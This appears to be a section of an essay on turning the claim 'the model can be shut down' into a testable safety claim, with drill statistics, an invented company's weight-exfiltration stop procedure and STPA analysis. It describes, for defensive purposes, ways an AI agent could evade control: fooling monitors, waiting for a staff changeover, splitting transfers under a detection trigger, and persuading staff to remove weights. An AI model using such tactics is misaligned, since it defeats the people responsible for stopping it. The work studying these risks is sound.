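| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 299 | almost 6 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 2,995 | about 57 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 29,956 | about 574 years |

A company that drills weekly can therefore support a SIL 1 figure within a year, but it can't reach SIL 3 by drills alone. Failures increase the number of drills needed. With one failure in 20 drills, the same standard supports only a claim that the failure rate is below about 22 percent.

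The drills must also resemble the emergency. Twenty rehearsals on Tuesday afternoons, with staff who know what is coming, are weak evidence that a stop would work on a Saturday night, and all three of OpenAI's alerts came at weekends. Unannounced drills at random hours are better evidence, and each counts as a success only if the stop was complete within the time limit.

### Chains and shared failures

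An intervention chain of six independent steps, each 95 percent reliable, works about 74 percent of the time. For the whole chain to reach 95 percent, each step must work about 99.1 percent of the time.

A company could test the steps separately, which is cheaper. If each of the six steps passes all 20 of its tests, the results support the same 86 percent success rate for the chain as 20 flawless drills of the full chain, but only if the steps fail independently. Separate tests also miss faults in the handovers between steps, such as an alert that goes to somebody who has left the company, whereas full drills test the handovers and don't require the steps to fail independently.

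Backups raise the same problem. In the Association's pipeline example, one valve would fail to close about 1 percent of the time. If the two valves failed independently, adding the second would make a failure about 80 times less likely. But the calculation assumes that a tenth of valve failures have a cause that affects both, such as bad maintenance, so the second valve makes a failure only about nine times less likely. Shared causes account for roughly 90 percent of the remaining risk.

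AI safeguards can fail together for many reasons. Clymer and colleagues consider an agent that other models watch. The watching models may make the same mistakes because they had similar training data, or one jailbreak may disable them all. The agent may discover a trick that fools every one of them, or the models may all be waiting for the same opportunity to misbehave. Releasing a system in stages helps with independent faults, because their rate rises visibly before several coincide, but coordinated misbehaviour might give no such warning.

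Independence is an especially poor assumption when a system resists, because the system can choose when to act. If a company's stop works at all times except during a one-hour staff changeover each week, a random fault would fall in that hour about 0.6 percent of the time. Drills at random hours would probably look excellent for years, because they measure the stop's average reliability. But an agent that knew about the changeover could wait for it and avoid being stopped every time.

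### Rewriting "the model can be shut down"

Take an invented company that wants to replace this claim with one that people could test. All its figures are illustrative.

A company that claims it can shut down a model first has to say what harm the shutdown prevents. Suppose the company fears that an agent will copy the model's weights to a computer elsewhere. The weights fill one terabyte, and the company limits outgoing traffic to 100 megabits per second, so a full copy takes about 22 hours, which is the intervention deadline for this harm. An agent could steal passwords much sooner, so the company needs a separate claim for that.

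"The model" must mean every copy, because any copy left online can finish the transfer. The list therefore includes test versions and internal copies as well as the public service. The company also sets the trigger at 10 gigabytes of outgoing data from any machine that holds the weights, so that nobody has to interpret it during an emergency. At the permitted speed, a transfer reaches that size in about 13 minutes.

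Under the claim, the duty security officer makes the decision without further approval, and a two-hour limit runs from the start of the transfer. If the limit ran from the alert instead, the claim would not cover detection, and a company could meet it every time even if it noticed each transfer a week late.

Reliability is the expensive part. If stopping the public service costs $2 million, 60 full drills would cost $120 million. The company therefore rehearses everything on a spare cluster and stops the real service only twice. It also hires a *red team*, people who play the adversary, to hide the transfer from the officer. The claim now reads:

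> If any copy of the model on the company's two main clusters starts sending its weights outside, the duty security officer will stop every copy within two hours. An outgoing transfer of 10 gigabytes from a machine that holds the weights is enough reason to do so, and the officer needs nobody's approval. In 60 unannounced drills on a spare cluster, at random hours, the officer met the two-hour limit every time, which supports a failure rate below 5 percent at 95 percent confidence. The company has also stopped the real service twice, both times within two hours. When a red team tried to hide the transfer, 6 of 40 drills took longer than two hours. The company accepts a cost of about $2 million for each stop, even if the alarm is false. The claim assumes that the traffic limit is working and that the list of copies is complete, and staff check both every day. The claim lapses if either assumption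 is false, if an ordinary drill fails, if the company changes the model, or if 30 days pass without a drill.

The revised claim is much less reassuring than the original but much more useful. One late stop in the next ordinary drill would void it, because one failure in 61 drills supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 7.5 percent. The company would then have to find the cause and either repair the chain or publish a weaker claim.

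The 5 percent failure rate is the one to use for accidental transfers. Somebody concerned about a model that hides its actions should start from the red team's 15 percent, and assume a higher rate if the model may be more inventive than the red team. Clymer and colleagues likewise argue that control arguments in general require developers to show that their red team is good enough at finding the strategies an AI system might use.

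### Two checks on the new claim

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that any public answer about who can stop an AI system should name an owner, a date, a number that others can measure, and a stop that somebody has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has yet used or tested the stop, the answer may say so instead.

The company's claim does badly on this test. It gives only a title, "duty security officer", but Rosenbacke and colleagues want a person who can later explain why they made a decision. The company should therefore name the executive who answers for the arrangement and state when it took effect. The company also ran its own drills, so an outsider should observe some of them and choose when they happen. Otherwise, staff could schedule easy drills or quietly discard a bad one.

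Their test is less demanding in other respects, because it doesn't require a time limit for the stop or a list of the copies it covers. A company could meet it by supplying a name, a date, a count of past stops and a witnessed test, and still need a week to shut down copies that can do their damage in a day. The test therefore works best as a check on who is responsible.

STPA, a technique from safety engineering for finding hazards, exposes another gap. It is based on STAMP, a model of accidents that treats safety as a control problem. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025) applies both to AI. An analyst identifies the losses to prevent, draws the loop of orders and feedback between the controller and the system, and then checks each order for four ways it could cause harm.

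| How an order can go wrong | Applied to a stop | What the company's claim provides |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is necessary | The officer sees the alert and lets the model continue | A fixed trigger and drills |
| Somebody gives it when it is unnecessary | A false alarm takes the service offline | An accepted cost |
| It comes at the wrong time | The stop comes after the copy is complete | A two-hour limit |
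| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Staff restart the model with the fault still there | Nothing |

The last row matters because OpenAI restarted its tests too soon in July, whereas Fable 5 stayed offline for almost three weeks. The company should also specify who may restart the model and what they must establish first. It might require the security team to explain the transfer and test a fix, with a review every 24 hours so that a false alarm doesn't keep the model offline for long.

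STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as designed. In a study of systems that keep a car in its lane, NHTSA compared STPA with an older technique, in which analysts consider how each of a system's functions could malfunction. The two analyses produced nearly the same hazards, but only STPA's list had a separate entry for the case in which neither the driver nor the car is steering. The analysts later decided that this case belonged under a hazard on both lists, a badly managed handover of control, so the difference was small. The example is still useful for AI companies, where a security team and a research team may each be able to stop an agent while each believes that the other is watching it.

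Barrett and colleagues also describe how controls weaken. After a period without accidents, an organisation may decide its precautions were unnecessary and relax them, although it may only have been lucky. People may also recognise that they should stop a system but refuse because they depend on it. The monthly drill requirement guards against the first problem but does less about the second, because stopping a spare cluster doesn't put $2 million at risk. Barrett and colleagues studied only a simple control loop in a system already operating, and they leave open whether the method would work for AI far more capable than people.

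### Emergencies without precedent

A company can run drills only for situations that somebody has thought of. Clymer and colleagues call rare, catastrophic failures "black swans", and note that a widely used system meets far more situations than its testers could try. The company learns nothing from sixty drills with an outgoing file transfer about an agent that persuades an employee to carry the weights out on a disk.

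This objection is correct about detection, since nobody can measure how often a monitor would notice a danger that nobody has imagined. It is weaker against the later steps, because waking the officer, finding the copies and cutting them off are much the same tasks whatever raised the alarm. Practicing them can therefore help in an emergency that no drill anticipated. The company can vary its scenarios to test more of the process, but it should still limit its claim to the harms it has rehearsed. If a harm would be irreversible and nobody can rehearse it, the safety case has to rely on something other than stopping the agent, such as never giving it the access it would need to cause that harm.

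### Numbers that look too exact

The 5 percent figure could seem more precise than it is, because it depends on drills that only approximate the real event and assumes the drills were independent. Ellims and Monkhouse found even the much better established ratings for cars hard to justify with evidence. They also argue that an accurate rating is irrelevant if engineers have set the wrong safety goal. For the AI company, a precise failure rate for stopping file transfers would be of little use if the real danger were stolen passwords.

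The uncertainty remains if a company leaves out the number, and even a rough number can show how much a safety case depends on its other premises. The sample case in Buhl and colleagues treats the risk as unacceptable if the yearly probability that the system causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is one in ten million or more. If a company's attempts to stop the system may fail 5 percent of the time, it can meet that target only by showing that emergencies which would kill 1,000 people if nobody intervened occur less than once in 500,000 years, which no drill programme could establish. A company that had written only "the model can be shut down" might never have noticed that its case depended almost entirely on such emergencies being extremely rare.

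Rosenbacke and colleagues expect companies to game any published measure as soon as it matters, and want an independent supervisor to keep the original logs. They warn against treating the number of stops as a score, because frequent stops may mean vigilant supervision or poor control earlier on. The company should therefore publish its failed drills and what it changed afterwards, along with its success rate.

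### What to keep secret

A published procedure can help an adversary. An agent that knew the company's trigger could send the weights in 9-gigabyte pieces from different machines. A criminal who knew the officer's name could threaten or deceive them. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that a public map of who holds which powers also shows where to apply pressure.

They suggest publishing that a record exists and what the outcome was, and showing the evidence to an independent supervisor. Anthropic did something similar with its report on Claude Opus 4.6, publishing a redacted version and giving METR the full text. The invented company could publish the harm, the time limit, the drill results, the conditions and the accountable executive, and keep the exact trigger and the duty rota confidential.

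The company should not rely on secrecy, though, because a capable agent inside its systems might find the confidential version too. It should give the red team the full procedure, including the trigger, and test whether the stop still works. If late stops rise from 6 in 40 to 30 in 40 once the red team knows about the 10-gigabyte rule, the company should replace that rule, for example with one that adds up all outgoing data over a day.
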